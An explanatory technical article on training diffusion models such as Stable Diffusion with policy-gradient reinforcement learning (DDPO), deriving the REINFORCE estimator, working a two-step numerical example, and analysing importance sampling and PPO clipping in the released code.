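# Training diffusion models on rewards with policy gradients

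## What is a diffusion model trained to do, and why train it on something else?

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that produces new images, sounds or molecules resembling a collection of examples. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a finished sample remains. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen work this way to turn a written prompt into a picture. Their developers trained them to imitate a very large set of captioned images, adjusting each model's parameters to make similar images more probable outputs.

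Since 2023, researchers have also trained diffusion models on rewards, which are numbers that score finished images. They do this with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that raises such scores by trial and error. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) named their version denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Understanding DDPO requires understanding the ordinary training it replaces.

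### Adding noise and taking it away

The standard formulation comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. One half of it, the forward process, involves no learning. It takes a training image x_0 and mixes in a little Gaussian noise (independent random numbers from a bell curve, one for each pixel value), then repeats this T times. A single step is

x_t = √α_t · x_(t-1) + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

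with α_t slightly below 1, so that the picture fades a little as the noise grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and let the added variance, 1 − α_t, rise from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the end practically nothing of the image survives. Sums of Gaussian variables are again Gaussian, which gives a shortcut from the clean image to any noise level:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t is the product of all the α's up to t and ε is standard Gaussian noise.

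The other half is the reverse process, and this is what the model learns. It begins with pure noise x_T and counts t down to 0. Each denoising step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution:

p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) = N( μ_θ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² I ).

Here θ is the parameters of a neural network, c is the prompt, and μ_θ is the mean, which the network computes from the current noisy image. The sampling procedure sets the variance σ_t² in advance for each t. The identity matrix I means that every pixel value receives independent noise with this variance. At each step, the program computes the mean and adds fresh noise, so two runs from the same x_T end in different images.

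Anyone who knows x_t and x_(t-1) can also compute the log-probability of that step, which is −‖x_(t-1) − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²) plus a constant. Policy gradient methods for diffusion models depend on this formula because there is no equally simple one for the log-probability of the finished image.

### The loss, and the likelihood behind it

Likelihood is the usual measure of how well a model imitates its data: the probability density that the model assigns to real images. For one complete trajectory, from x_T down to x_0, the density is a product of Gaussians and easy to compute. But many trajectories could have ended in the same picture, and the likelihood of the picture adds them all up:

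p_θ(x_0) = ∫ p(x_T) · p_θ(x_(T-1) | x_T) ⋯ p_θ(x_0 | x_1) dx_1 ⋯ dx_T.

For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and 1,000 steps, that is an integral over roughly three million variables, with a neural network inside nearly every factor. No formula solves it, which is why the exact likelihood is called intractable. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, explain that exact likelihoods are available when the sampler is deterministic, meaning each starting noise leads to only one image, but calculating them requires extra derivatives. For samplers that add noise at every step, the literature reports only bounds.

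Training uses such a bound. To state it one needs the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = E_(x∼p) [ log p(x) − log q(x) ].

Here E is an average over samples drawn from p. The divergence is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ², it reduces to ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² / (2σ²), which is again a scaled squared distance between means.

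The evidence lower bound is a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood:

log p_θ(x_0) ≥ E_q [ log p_θ(x_0, …, x_T) − log q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0) ],

where q is the forward process, so that the average runs over noisy versions of a real image. Ho and colleagues rewrote the bound as a sum made up mostly of KL divergences, one per denoising step. Each compares the model's step with the step one would take if one already knew the clean image. Both are Gaussian, so each comparison comes down to the distance between two means. They then had the network predict the noise ε instead of the mean (either determines the other), and arrived at a very plain loss:

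L(θ) = E [ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² ].

In practice this means taking a training image, picking a random t, adding noise, having the network guess the noise, and penalising the squared error. This loss differs slightly from the exact bound, which gives the squared errors weights that depend on t. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights.

### Prompts, latent images and guidance

A text encoder turns the prompt c into numbers that the denoising network takes as an additional input. Stable Diffusion denoises latent images, which are smaller arrays of numbers, rather than pixels. An autoencoder, a separate network trained beforehand, compresses each picture into a latent image, and its decoder turns the final latent image into a picture. For such models, x_t denotes the latent image. Black and colleagues froze the text encoder and the autoencoder and trained only the denoising network.

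Models of this kind tend to follow their prompts too loosely, and nearly all of them correct for it when sampling. The usual correction is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the prompt goes missing at random for a fraction of the images, so a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At each sampling step the program mixes the two predictions:

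ε̃ = w · ε_θ(x_t, c, t) + (1 − w) · ε_θ(x_t, t).

With w = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger w moves the result past that prediction, further from what the model would predict without a prompt. (In Ho and Salimans's notation, w is smaller by one, so the ordinary prediction has w = 0.) Using a larger w requires two passes through the network per step and makes the samples less varied.

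Ho and Salimans measured that loss on 64-by-64 images from ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, using two scores. The Inception score is high when a classifier recognises the generated images with confidence and finds many classes among them. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. As w went from 1 to 5, in the notation used here, the Inception score rose from about 54 to 260. FID first improved from 1.80 to 1.55 at w = 1.1, then worsened to 26 at w = 5. Individual images became crisper, but the set as a whole became less like the real data. Black and colleagues set w to 5 in their experiments, the top of that range, but the two models differ too much for the numbers to carry over.

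Guidance already departs from imitation, because with w above 1 the sampler no longer draws from the distribution the model was trained to fit. Developers accepted this because the pictures looked better. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted guidance.

### What likelihood leaves out

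Someone who wants images with small file sizes can't ask for them in a prompt. Captions rarely state file size, as Black and colleagues point out, so the training data doesn't teach the model to link words to it. One could filter a dataset for small files and train the model to imitate those, but the filtering already uses a score from outside the data. The same difficulty arises whenever the goal is to do better than the examples. *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (Black, 2023), a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of drug design, where a molecule must be physically plausible but should also be as effective as possible.

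Black and colleagues also object that stricter likelihood training often makes images worse. The clearest evidence comes from the original experiments of Ho and colleagues, who trained the same kind of network on the exact bound and on the simplified loss, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. The exact bound gave a slightly better likelihood, 3.70 against 3.75 bits per dimension (the length of code needed to store the images, so lower is better), but much worse images, with an FID of 13.51 against 3.17. They also found that more than half of the code length described detail too fine for the eye to notice. Training for likelihood therefore emphasizes that detail. The simplified loss drops the bound's weights on the individual steps, which shifts the emphasis to the noisier steps, where the large shapes form.

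This is less general than the complaint suggests. Black and colleagues cite *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021) as one example of the stricter training, but that paper reported both competitive likelihoods and high sample quality. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that Kingma and Gao reached the best FID scores of the time on high-resolution ImageNet while optimising the evidence lower bound, with simple data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

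*Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) combines two CIFAR-10 models, one built for image quality (3.21 bits, FID 2.02) and one built for likelihood (2.64 bits, FID 9.37). The first model handles the noisy part of the trajectory, and the second removes the last, almost imperceptible noise. The combination scored 2.63 bits and an FID of 2.01, about as good as the better model on each measure. The conflict between likelihood and image quality seems to depend on which noise levels training emphasizes, and combining models can apparently remove most of it, at least on small images.

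Likelihood does worse as a way of ranking single pictures. Karczewski and colleagues built a sampler to find the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest probability, and got blurred pictures and flat cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. When they blurred photographs of faces, the likelihood always rose, and it rose more with stronger blur. Across 1,344 such images, pictures containing less information, as measured by the size of their PNG files, had higher likelihood, with a correlation of 97%. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar bias on ImageNet, where keeping the 10,000 most likely of 12,000 generated images favoured simple subjects on clean backgrounds.

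Even without the complaint about quality, there is a reason to train on another objective. A model with perfect likelihood would reproduce its training distribution exactly, including its file sizes, so it would not help someone who wanted smaller files.

### Expected reward as the objective

Black and colleagues replace the loss with the average score of the model's own finished images:

J(θ) = E_(c∼p(c), x_0∼p_θ(x_0|c)) [ r(x_0, c) ].

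J is the average reward r over many images x_0, each generated by the model for a prompt c drawn from a list the designer has chosen. Training aims to make J as large as possible. The formula uses no dataset of images. The reward function can be any program that returns a number, and training doesn't require differentiating it or knowing how it works.

The formula also has no term for realism or variety. If one picture of a cat scores higher than every other, a model that returns that picture for every random seed is optimal for the prompt. A common safeguard subtracts a KL penalty, λ · KL(p_θ ‖ p_pretrained), to discourage the model from moving away from the pretrained one; λ sets the penalty's strength. Black and colleagues trained without this penalty, relying instead on starting from a pretrained model and choosing by hand the last saved version before the images began to deteriorate.

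The methods for raising J and their vocabulary come from reinforcement learning. In each state, an agent (the program that makes the choices) takes an action, may receive a reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, and the aim is to maximize the average total reward per trajectory. In DDPO, the denoising network defines the policy, and each denoising step is an action.

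Data is on-policy when the current policy produced it, and off-policy when an older or different policy did. This distinction doesn't matter in ordinary diffusion training because the training images don't depend on the model. In reward training, the model generates its own training data, so each update leaves the images already collected slightly out of date. Basic policy gradient methods require on-policy data, so they must keep generating new images and evaluating their rewards.

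Some rewards are computed directly from the image and measure a property exactly, such as the file size after JPEG compression. Others are learned by training a network on people's ratings of many images, so that it predicts how they would rate a new one. These predictions can be wrong for images unlike the ones people rated. A reward can also come from an existing general-purpose model, such as a vision-language model, which takes an image and answers questions about it in text. Black and colleagues had such a model describe each image and scored how closely the description matched the prompt. With this kind of reward, errors in the model's description carry over into the score.

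The reward is nearly always a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for what the designer wants. Scores for beauty or fit to a prompt stand in for human judgement. File size is also a proxy. A blank grey square compresses better than any picture of a dog, but someone who trains a model to make small files from the prompt "a dog" presumably still wants the picture to show a dog.

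## How does denoising become a sequence of decisions?

To apply reinforcement learning to a diffusion model, one must first define an action. Black and colleagues considered two options, treating either the finished image or a single denoising step as the action. Both lead to the same objective J, the average reward of the model's images. Policy gradient methods need the probability of each action, and the two options differ in whether a program can compute it.

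### Two decision problems, one objective

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, actions and rewards, how a trajectory begins, and how one state leads to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. For a diffusion model the two versions look like this:

| | One-step framing | Multi-step framing |
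|---|---|---|
| First state | a prompt c | a prompt c, t = T, pure noise x_T |
| State | c | (c, t, x_t) |
| Action | the finished image x_0 | the next image x_(t-1) |
| Next state | none, the episode ends | (c, t−1, x_(t-1)) |
| Reward | r(x_0, c) | r(x_0, c) for the last action, 0 for the others |
| Probability of an action | an intractable integral | a Gaussian formula |

The multi-step framing treats each denoising step as a separate action, rather than treating the whole process as one action. The state consists of the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy image, because the network computes the mean of the next step from these three inputs. Given this state, earlier images in the trajectory don't affect the next step, so the Markov condition holds.

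State transitions are deterministic. The image the model samples becomes the current image, t falls by one, and the prompt stays the same. All the randomness comes from the starting noise and the noise in the model's steps, unlike in a game or a robotics task, where the environment can respond to an action in ways the agent can't fully predict.

Both problems have the same objective, so any change to θ that raises the expected reward in one raises it by the same amount in the other. The rewards along a multi-step trajectory add up to r(x_0, c), since every reward except the last is zero. The final images follow the distribution p_θ(x_0 | c) by definition, so averaging this sum over trajectories gives J.

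A policy gradient in the one-step framing needs log p_θ(x_0 | c), which is intractable, so a method that keeps this framing has to use something computable instead. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) uses the denoising loss. It repeats ordinary diffusion training on the model's own images, with weights that depend on their rewards. Because the denoising loss comes from a bound on the likelihood, Black and colleagues describe RWR as optimising J only very approximately.

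When each denoising step is treated as an action, the Gaussian formula gives that action's log-probability exactly, even though fifty steps in a row can produce an arbitrarily complicated distribution of images. *VGGRPO* (2026), a paper on training video generators, presents this contrast as the key insight behind DDPO.

### Deriving the gradient

A policy gradient is an estimate, made from sampled trajectories, of how to change θ so that J rises. The derivation below treats a single prompt c; averaging over prompts afterwards changes nothing. Let τ stand for a complete trajectory x_T, …, x_0, and ∇ for the derivative with respect to θ. It begins with the definition of expected reward:

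∇J = ∇ ∫ p_θ(x_0 | c) · r(x_0, c) dx_0.

The probability of an image is the sum over all trajectories that end in it, so one can integrate over whole trajectories instead:

∇J = ∇ ∫ p_θ(τ | c) · r(x_0, c) dτ.

The reward function contains no model parameters. Moving the derivative inside the integral therefore leaves r alone:

∇J = ∫ ∇p_θ(τ | c) · r(x_0, c) dτ.

Sampling can't estimate this expression yet, because it isn't an average over trajectories that the model generates. But the derivative of log p is ∇p / p, which means that ∇p = p · ∇log p. Substituting this puts the probability back:

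∇J = ∫ p_θ(τ | c) · ∇log p_θ(τ | c) · r(x_0, c) dτ = E_τ [ r(x_0, c) · ∇log p_θ(τ | c) ].

Now a program can generate trajectories and average the quantity in brackets. Nobody has to solve the integral over trajectories, because sampling approximates it. What remains is the log-probability of one known trajectory. A trajectory's probability is a product of steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p_θ(τ | c) = log p(x_T) + log p_θ(x_(T-1) | x_T, c) + ⋯ + log p_θ(x_0 | x_1, c).

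The starting noise x_T always comes from the same Gaussian, whatever θ is, so its term has a derivative of zero. This leaves

∇J = E_τ [ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) ], with t running from 1 to T.

Ronald Williams published this kind of estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It is also called the score-function estimator, because statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the score (this is unrelated to scoring an image). Black and colleagues print the sum with t starting at 0, but that would require an image x_(-1), and there are only T steps. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) sum from 1 to T.

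The only delicate step in the proof is moving the derivative inside the integral. Fan and Lee (2023) proved an earlier version of the result in *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*, assuming that the probability times the reward, and its gradient, are continuous in both θ and the images. Fan and colleagues assume only continuity in θ. The weaker assumption is useful because many rewards are discontinuous in the image. The output of a yes-or-no judge, for example, can flip after a tiny change in the image, but this doesn't affect continuity in θ. A fully rigorous proof would also have to rule out expressions that grow too fast to integrate, which is rarely a problem when the reward is bounded.

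In practice, the program generates a batch of images, stores every intermediate x_t, and computes one reward per finished image. Then it recomputes the network's mean at each stored step and differentiates the log-probability of the x_(t-1) it drew. It multiplies each of these gradients by the trajectory's reward, adds them over the steps, and averages over the batch. No derivative has to pass between denoising steps. Fan and Lee point to this as an advantage in memory and numerical stability, because a derivative that passes through a long chain of steps can shrink toward zero or grow extremely large.

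The formula averages over trajectories from the current model, so reusing a batch after updating the model requires a correction called importance sampling.

### What a single step contributes

For Gaussian steps the gradient has a simple form. The model drew x_(t-1) = μ_θ + σ_t · ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Differentiating the log-probability, −‖x_(t-1) − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²) plus a constant, gives

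∇log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) = ((x_(t-1) − μ_θ) / σ_t²) · ∇μ_θ = (ε / σ_t) · ∇μ_θ.

For an image, ε has one entry per pixel value, ∇μ_θ contains the derivative of each entry of the mean with respect to each parameter, and the product sums over the entries.

Each step therefore contributes the noise drawn at that step, multiplied by the final reward. If the reward was high, the update moves the model's predicted mean in the direction of that noise, making a similar step more likely from the same x_t.

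When all rewards are positive, every sample pulls the mean towards itself, and samples with higher rewards pull harder. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the same formula for a two-dimensional toy problem in which each reward is measured relative to the group's average. Samples with above-average rewards then pull the mean towards themselves, and those with below-average rewards push it away.

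Subtracting a fixed number from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because the noise ε averages to zero and so does a constant multiplied by ε. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses this argument for any baseline that doesn't depend on the noise drawn. The subtraction does change the variance of the gradient estimates.

During differentiation, the code must treat the stored x_(t-1) as a fixed number while μ_θ varies with θ. If it mistakenly treats x_(t-1) as a function of θ too, the difference x_(t-1) − μ_θ equals σ_t · ε for every θ, so the gradient is zero.

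### A two-step example

A simple example is a diffusion model that generates single numbers instead of images and has only one parameter, θ, which is currently 0. The starting noise x_2 comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the two denoising steps draws the next value from a Gaussian with mean 0.5x + θ and standard deviation σ = 0.5, where x is the current value. The reward is the final value, x_0.

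Suppose the program draws x_2 = 0.4 and then the noises 0.6 and −0.2:

x_1 = 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.5

x_0 = 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · (−0.2) = 0.15.

The mean increases by the same amount as θ, so ∇μ_θ = 1 and each step contributes ε / σ. The step from x_2 to x_1 contributes 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and the step from x_1 to x_0 contributes −0.2 / 0.5 = −0.4. Their sum is 0.8, and multiplying by the reward of 0.15 gives a gradient estimate of 0.12.

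This model is simple enough to find the true gradient by hand. Written out in full,

x_0 = 0.25 x_2 + 1.5 θ + 0.25 ε_2 + 0.5 ε_1,

where ε_2 and ε_1 are the noises of the steps that start from x_2 and x_1. The random terms average to zero, so J = 1.5 θ and the gradient is 1.5.

The estimate of 0.12 is far too low. The last step's contribution even had the wrong sign. Raising θ at that step would also have raised x_0, but the noise there was negative while the final reward was positive. The formula weights every step by the same final reward, including steps whose noise made the result worse, so it relies on averaging over many samples to cancel these errors.

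How much averaging does it take? At θ = 0 the reward has a variance of 0.375, the sum of the two contributions has a variance of 8, and the covariance between them is 1.5. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, the variance of the product is 0.375 · 8 + 1.5² = 5.25, so one estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.29. That is larger than the gradient itself, and one trajectory in six yields an estimate with the wrong sign. With 256 trajectories, the number that Black and colleagues collected before each round of updates, the standard error falls to 2.29 / 16, or about 0.14. (A real model has many more parameters and steps, so the same number of trajectories need not give the same relative precision there.)

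The probability of the finished sample is known in this example, which allows a comparison that is impossible for real images. At θ = 0, x_0 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.375. The one-step gradient estimate is 4x_0², which is 0.09 for the trajectory above. It also averages 1.5, but its standard deviation is 2.12 instead of 2.29.

*DIA* (2026), which deals with diffusion models that choose actions in control tasks, explains that the two formulas must agree on average because, once the finished output is fixed, the return doesn't depend on the denoising path that led to it. The one-step formula in effect averages over all paths to the same x_0, whereas the multi-step formula uses only the path that occurred. The multi-step estimates therefore scatter more, but they use probabilities that a program can compute. The extra scatter is small here, though it may well be larger with fifty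 steps and a neural network.

### Rewards without derivatives

In the final formula, r appears only as a number that multiplies the gradient. Nothing ever differentiates it.

Suppose the reward in the example is instead 1 if x_0 is positive and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so differentiating the reward gives no information about how to improve the model. But the expected reward is the probability that x_0 is positive, which rises smoothly with θ and has a slope of about 0.98 at θ = 0. The policy gradient estimates this slope from sampled trajectories. The trajectory above ended at 0.15 and so earns a reward of 1, which gives an estimate of 0.8, and the average over many trajectories is about 0.98.

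The noise makes the expected reward smooth. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* shows this for a single Gaussian action. The expected reward is the reward function averaged over points near the mean, and the gradient of this average with respect to the mean is exactly the average of reward times ε / σ.

For a model like Stable Diffusion, r can therefore include any processing after the last denoising step, such as decoding, JPEG compression, or description by a vision-language model.

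Fan and Lee give another reason for wanting this, which applies even when derivatives exist. Their reward came from a critic, a function trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. If the critic is flat around a generated image, its derivative there is zero and provides no signal, but its value may still correctly show that the image is poor. They also note that the drawback is higher variance. In the example with reward x_0, differentiating the reward directly gives 1.5 for every trajectory, so that estimate has no variance.

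### Samplers without noise

The derivation assumes that every denoising step is random, but many fast samplers are deterministic. They add no noise after the start, so σ_t = 0 and ε / σ_t is undefined. The distribution over the next image is a spike at one point, and the slightest change in θ moves the spike away from the recorded image, so there is no log-probability to differentiate.

*CrystalGRPO* (2026), which trains a model to predict crystal structures, identifies this as one of two failures. The other is a lack of exploration, since a deterministic sampler can't produce different continuations from the same point to compare their rewards.

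In the example, the gradient of the objective J is 1.5 for every value of σ, including zero, but the variance of one estimate is 4.75 + 0.125 / σ². Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 2.29 to 7.4, and at σ = 0.01 it reaches 35. Averaging 256 trajectories then gives a standard error of 2.2, which is larger than the gradient itself. Therefore, a sampler with very little noise is almost as unsuitable for this estimator as one with none.

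With a deterministic sampler, one can still differentiate the final output with respect to θ. As *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the only randomness is then in the starting noise, and the gradient formula contains the derivative of the reward. This approach therefore requires a differentiable reward.

*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler, generates a cluster of trajectories from slightly different starting noises, and defines an artificial policy from the distances between them. This restores a probability to differentiate, though it is the probability under this surrogate policy rather than under the sampler. The more common solution is to put noise back into the sampler during training.

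### Where the idea came from

Eight years before DDPO, *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making* (Bachman and Precup, 2015) described image generation as a Markov decision process. One section discusses the first diffusion model, which Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had published earlier that year, so Black and colleagues aren't quite right to cite the paper as predating diffusion models. The section treats the model's training as a form of guided policy search, in which a guide policy with access to extra information produces trajectories, and a second policy, which won't have that information when it is used, learns to imitate them. For a diffusion model, the extra information is the real image. Adding noise to the image step by step and reversing the sequence gives a trajectory from noise to that image. On this view, ordinary diffusion training is already a form of imitation learning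 in the multi-step decision problem.

Bachman and Precup trained models to fill in missing parts of small pictures over several rounds of refinement. On handwritten digits with a 14-by-14 square removed, their best model had a negative log-likelihood of 170, against 374 for a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative model (lower is better). Their models made a sequence of decisions, but they measured success by the likelihood of the true pixels, not by an outside reward. They trained by passing derivatives through the sampled steps instead of using the REINFORCE gradient.

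In January 2023, Fan and Lee trained diffusion models with a policy gradient, which they believed was the first use of reinforcement learning on such models. They wanted to generate images in fewer steps. A model that imitates the reversed noising process needs many small steps, and they suspected that a model free to depart from that process might reach the same images sooner. They therefore rewarded only the final image, using a critic trained to find the largest difference it could between generated and real images. This critic is much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where one network learns to detect the output of another. Training alternated between improving the critic and updating the diffusion model with the policy gradient. With 10 sampling steps, the resulting models matched or surpassed the image quality of a standard 1,000-step model.

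This reward was unusual in two ways. It changed throughout training, because the critic had to be updated as the model changed. It was also meant to make the model match the training data, so the goal was still imitation even though the method was reinforcement learning.

In May 2023, two groups independently replaced the critic with a fixed reward and applied the gradient to Stable Diffusion. Black and colleagues generalised Fan and Lee's derivation to any reward function and trained on up to 398 prompts at once. Fan, Lee and colleagues used a reward model trained on human judgements of images, added a KL penalty, and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt.

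Later authors tend to trace the idea to these two papers. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025), for example, lists both among the first to formulate denoising as a Markov decision process, although Fan and Lee had already written out the same construction in January 2023. The 2025 paper also cites later continuous-time versions, which have no separate steps.

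The multi-step decision problem is still the usual starting point. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it to introduce policy-based training, and *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applies both the problem and the gradient to discrete flow models, whose samples consist of symbols instead of continuous pixel values. This works because the derivation needs only a step probability that a program can compute and differentiate, until the end, where it uses the Gaussian formula to obtain ε / σ_t.

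## What makes the policy gradient work in practice?

The plain gradient estimate is noisy, and it allows only one update per batch of images. DDPO reduces the noise by comparing each image's reward with the rewards of other images for the same prompt. It also makes four updates per batch by correcting for how the model changes between updates. Both techniques come from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the correction behaves differently when a single action consists of thousands of numbers.

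### One training iteration

Each iteration begins with 256 prompts drawn at random from the training list, so the same prompt can come up more than once. For each prompt, the model generates an image in 50 denoising steps. The program stores every intermediate latent image and the log-probability of every step, 12,800 steps in all. It then decodes the finished images and queries the reward function once for each.

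Next, the program subtracts the average reward for the prompt from each image's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation for that prompt. The result, called the image's advantage, replaces the raw reward in the gradient formula. The program then splits the images into four minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, it recomputes the network's mean at all 3,200 stored steps, compares the new log-probabilities with the stored ones, adds up the gradients, and updates the parameters once. After the four updates, it discards the images and generates new ones.

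Black and colleagues used these settings in nearly all their experiments:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Denoising steps per image | 50 |
| Guidance weight w | 5 |
| Images per iteration | 256 |
| Updates per iteration | 4, each on 64 images |
| Clip range | 0.0001 |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.00001, weight decay 0.0001 |
| Maximum gradient norm | 1 |

AdamW is a standard optimiser that scales each parameter's change according to the recent size of its gradient. The last row means that the program shrinks any gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1.

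The training loop in Hugging Face's *ddpo trainer* (2023), adapted from Black's code, shuffles the steps of each trajectory, differentiates them one at a time, and adds up the gradients. It can do this because no derivative passes between steps.

Black and colleagues also tried a simpler version that makes a single update from all 256 images and needs no correction. It did slightly worse for the same number of reward queries, probably because it made fewer updates.

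### Four updates from one batch

Only the first minibatch meets the model that generated it. By the time the program reaches the fourth, three updates have changed the parameters, and the stored trajectories come from a slightly different distribution than the gradient formula requires. Importance sampling corrects for such a mismatch. For any quantity f and two distributions p and q,

E_(x∼p) [ f(x) ] = E_(x∼q) [ (p(x) / q(x)) · f(x) ],

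provided that q can produce everything p can. Samples that p would produce more often than q count for more, and the others count for less. For a denoising step, the weight is the importance ratio

ρ_t = p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) / p_old(x_(t-1) | x_t, c),

where p_old is the model that sampled the step. With A for the advantage, the gradient becomes

∇J ≈ E_(τ∼old) [ Σ_t ρ_t · ∇log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) · A ].

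Black and colleagues write an equals sign here (with the reward r in place of A), but in general the two sides are equal only while the two models are the same. New parameters change all fifty steps of a trajectory, so an exact correction would multiply all fifty ratios into one weight. Using a single ratio leaves out that the updated model would arrive at different images x_t and continue differently from x_(t-1). The approximation is good for small changes, and a single ratio varies far less than the product of all fifty would.

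Even a single ratio becomes unreliable when the models move apart. A few samples then receive very large weights and most receive almost none, so the average depends on a handful of steps. Black and colleagues therefore add a safeguard from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. At each step, the program maximises

min( ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) · A ),

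where clip replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit, and κ is the clip range. While ρ_t lies between the limits, the derivative of this expression is the importance-sampling gradient above.

Suppose κ = 0.2 and a step has an advantage of 2. If its ratio has risen to 1.3, the unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped term is 2.4. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the step contributes no gradient. Earlier updates have already raised the step's probability by as much as this batch can justify. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, the terms are 1.4 and 1.6. The minimum is now the unclipped term, which still depends on the model, so an update can restore the probability of a good step that earlier updates accidentally made less likely. For negative advantages the rule is reversed, and a step stops contributing once its ratio falls below 1 − κ.

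Clipping removes only the incentive from one step to move the model further, so the model can still move further if gradients from other steps push in the same direction. Clipping also has no effect in the first update of an iteration, when every ratio is 1.

### How far a small update moves the ratio

*Proximal Policy Optimization*, from the documentation of an OpenAI teaching library, gives a default clip range of 0.2. Black and colleagues used 0.0001, 2,000 times smaller. They report that diffusion models need a very small value but don't explain why. The log of the importance ratio helps explain why.

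The old model drew x_(t-1) = μ_old + σ_t · ε. Suppose an update moves the mean to μ_old + σ_t · δ, so that δ is the shift measured in units of σ_t. The constants in the two log-probabilities cancel, leaving

log ρ_t = ‖x_(t-1) − μ_old‖² / (2σ_t²) − ‖x_(t-1) − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²)

= ‖ε‖² / 2 − ‖ε − δ‖² / 2

= ε·δ − ‖δ‖² / 2.

The dot product ε·δ has mean zero and variance ‖δ‖². The log ratio therefore has mean −‖δ‖²/2 and standard deviation ‖δ‖. (The mean is the negative of the KL divergence between the old and new steps.)

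A latent image in Stable Diffusion has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. If an update shifts each by only 0.001σ, then ‖δ‖² = 16,384 × 0.000001 = 0.0164. The log ratio has mean −0.008 and standard deviation 0.13, so most ratios lie between about 0.87 and 1.13. The shift in any single number is too small to detect from one sample, but the shifts add up over the whole latent image.

With a shift of 0.01σ, the log ratio has a mean of −0.82 and a standard deviation of 1.28. With a shift of 0.1σ, these become −82 and 12.8, so nearly every ratio is practically zero. The expected ratio is still exactly 1 because extremely rare samples have enormous ratios, but no realistic batch will contain one of them.

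An exact correction for the whole trajectory would multiply the ratios from all the steps. With a shift of 0.001σ at each of fifty steps, the log of that product has a standard deviation of about 0.9, seven times that of a single step's log ratio.

### What a clip range of 0.0001 means

If the program applied a clip range of 0.0001 to these ratios, even a shift as small as 0.001σ would leave only about one step in 1,600 within the limits. Roughly half of the remaining steps would contribute nothing to the gradient, because they would have moved in the direction that clipping cuts off.

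The released code in Hugging Face's *modeling_sd_base.py* (2023) averages the log-probabilities of the numbers in the latent image, although the log-probability of the whole step is their sum. For text, the example code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* adds the log-probabilities of the tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one by one.

Taking the mean divides the log ratio by 16,384. A limit of 0.0001 on the averaged value corresponds to 1.64 on the true log ratio, so the true ratio can range from about 0.19 to 5.1 before clipping begins. This is much looser than the usual PPO range of 0.8 to 1.2. In the example with a 0.001σ shift, the averaged log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.0000078, so clipping would almost never occur. Clipping becomes common only when the shift reaches about 0.013σ per number.

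Averaging also nearly removes the importance correction. A step whose true ratio is 2 should count twice as much, but its averaged ratio is 1.00004. The method in this code is therefore close to the plain policy gradient on images from a slightly older version of the model, with a cutoff for steps whose probability has already changed a lot. Averaging makes every gradient 16,384 times smaller too, but AdamW largely cancels this constant factor.

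The paper's own experiments used a separate program, published on GitHub and written for TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. It probably averages too. If it summed, most steps would leave the clip range before each number had shifted by even a millionth of σ, and a useful update could hardly be that small.

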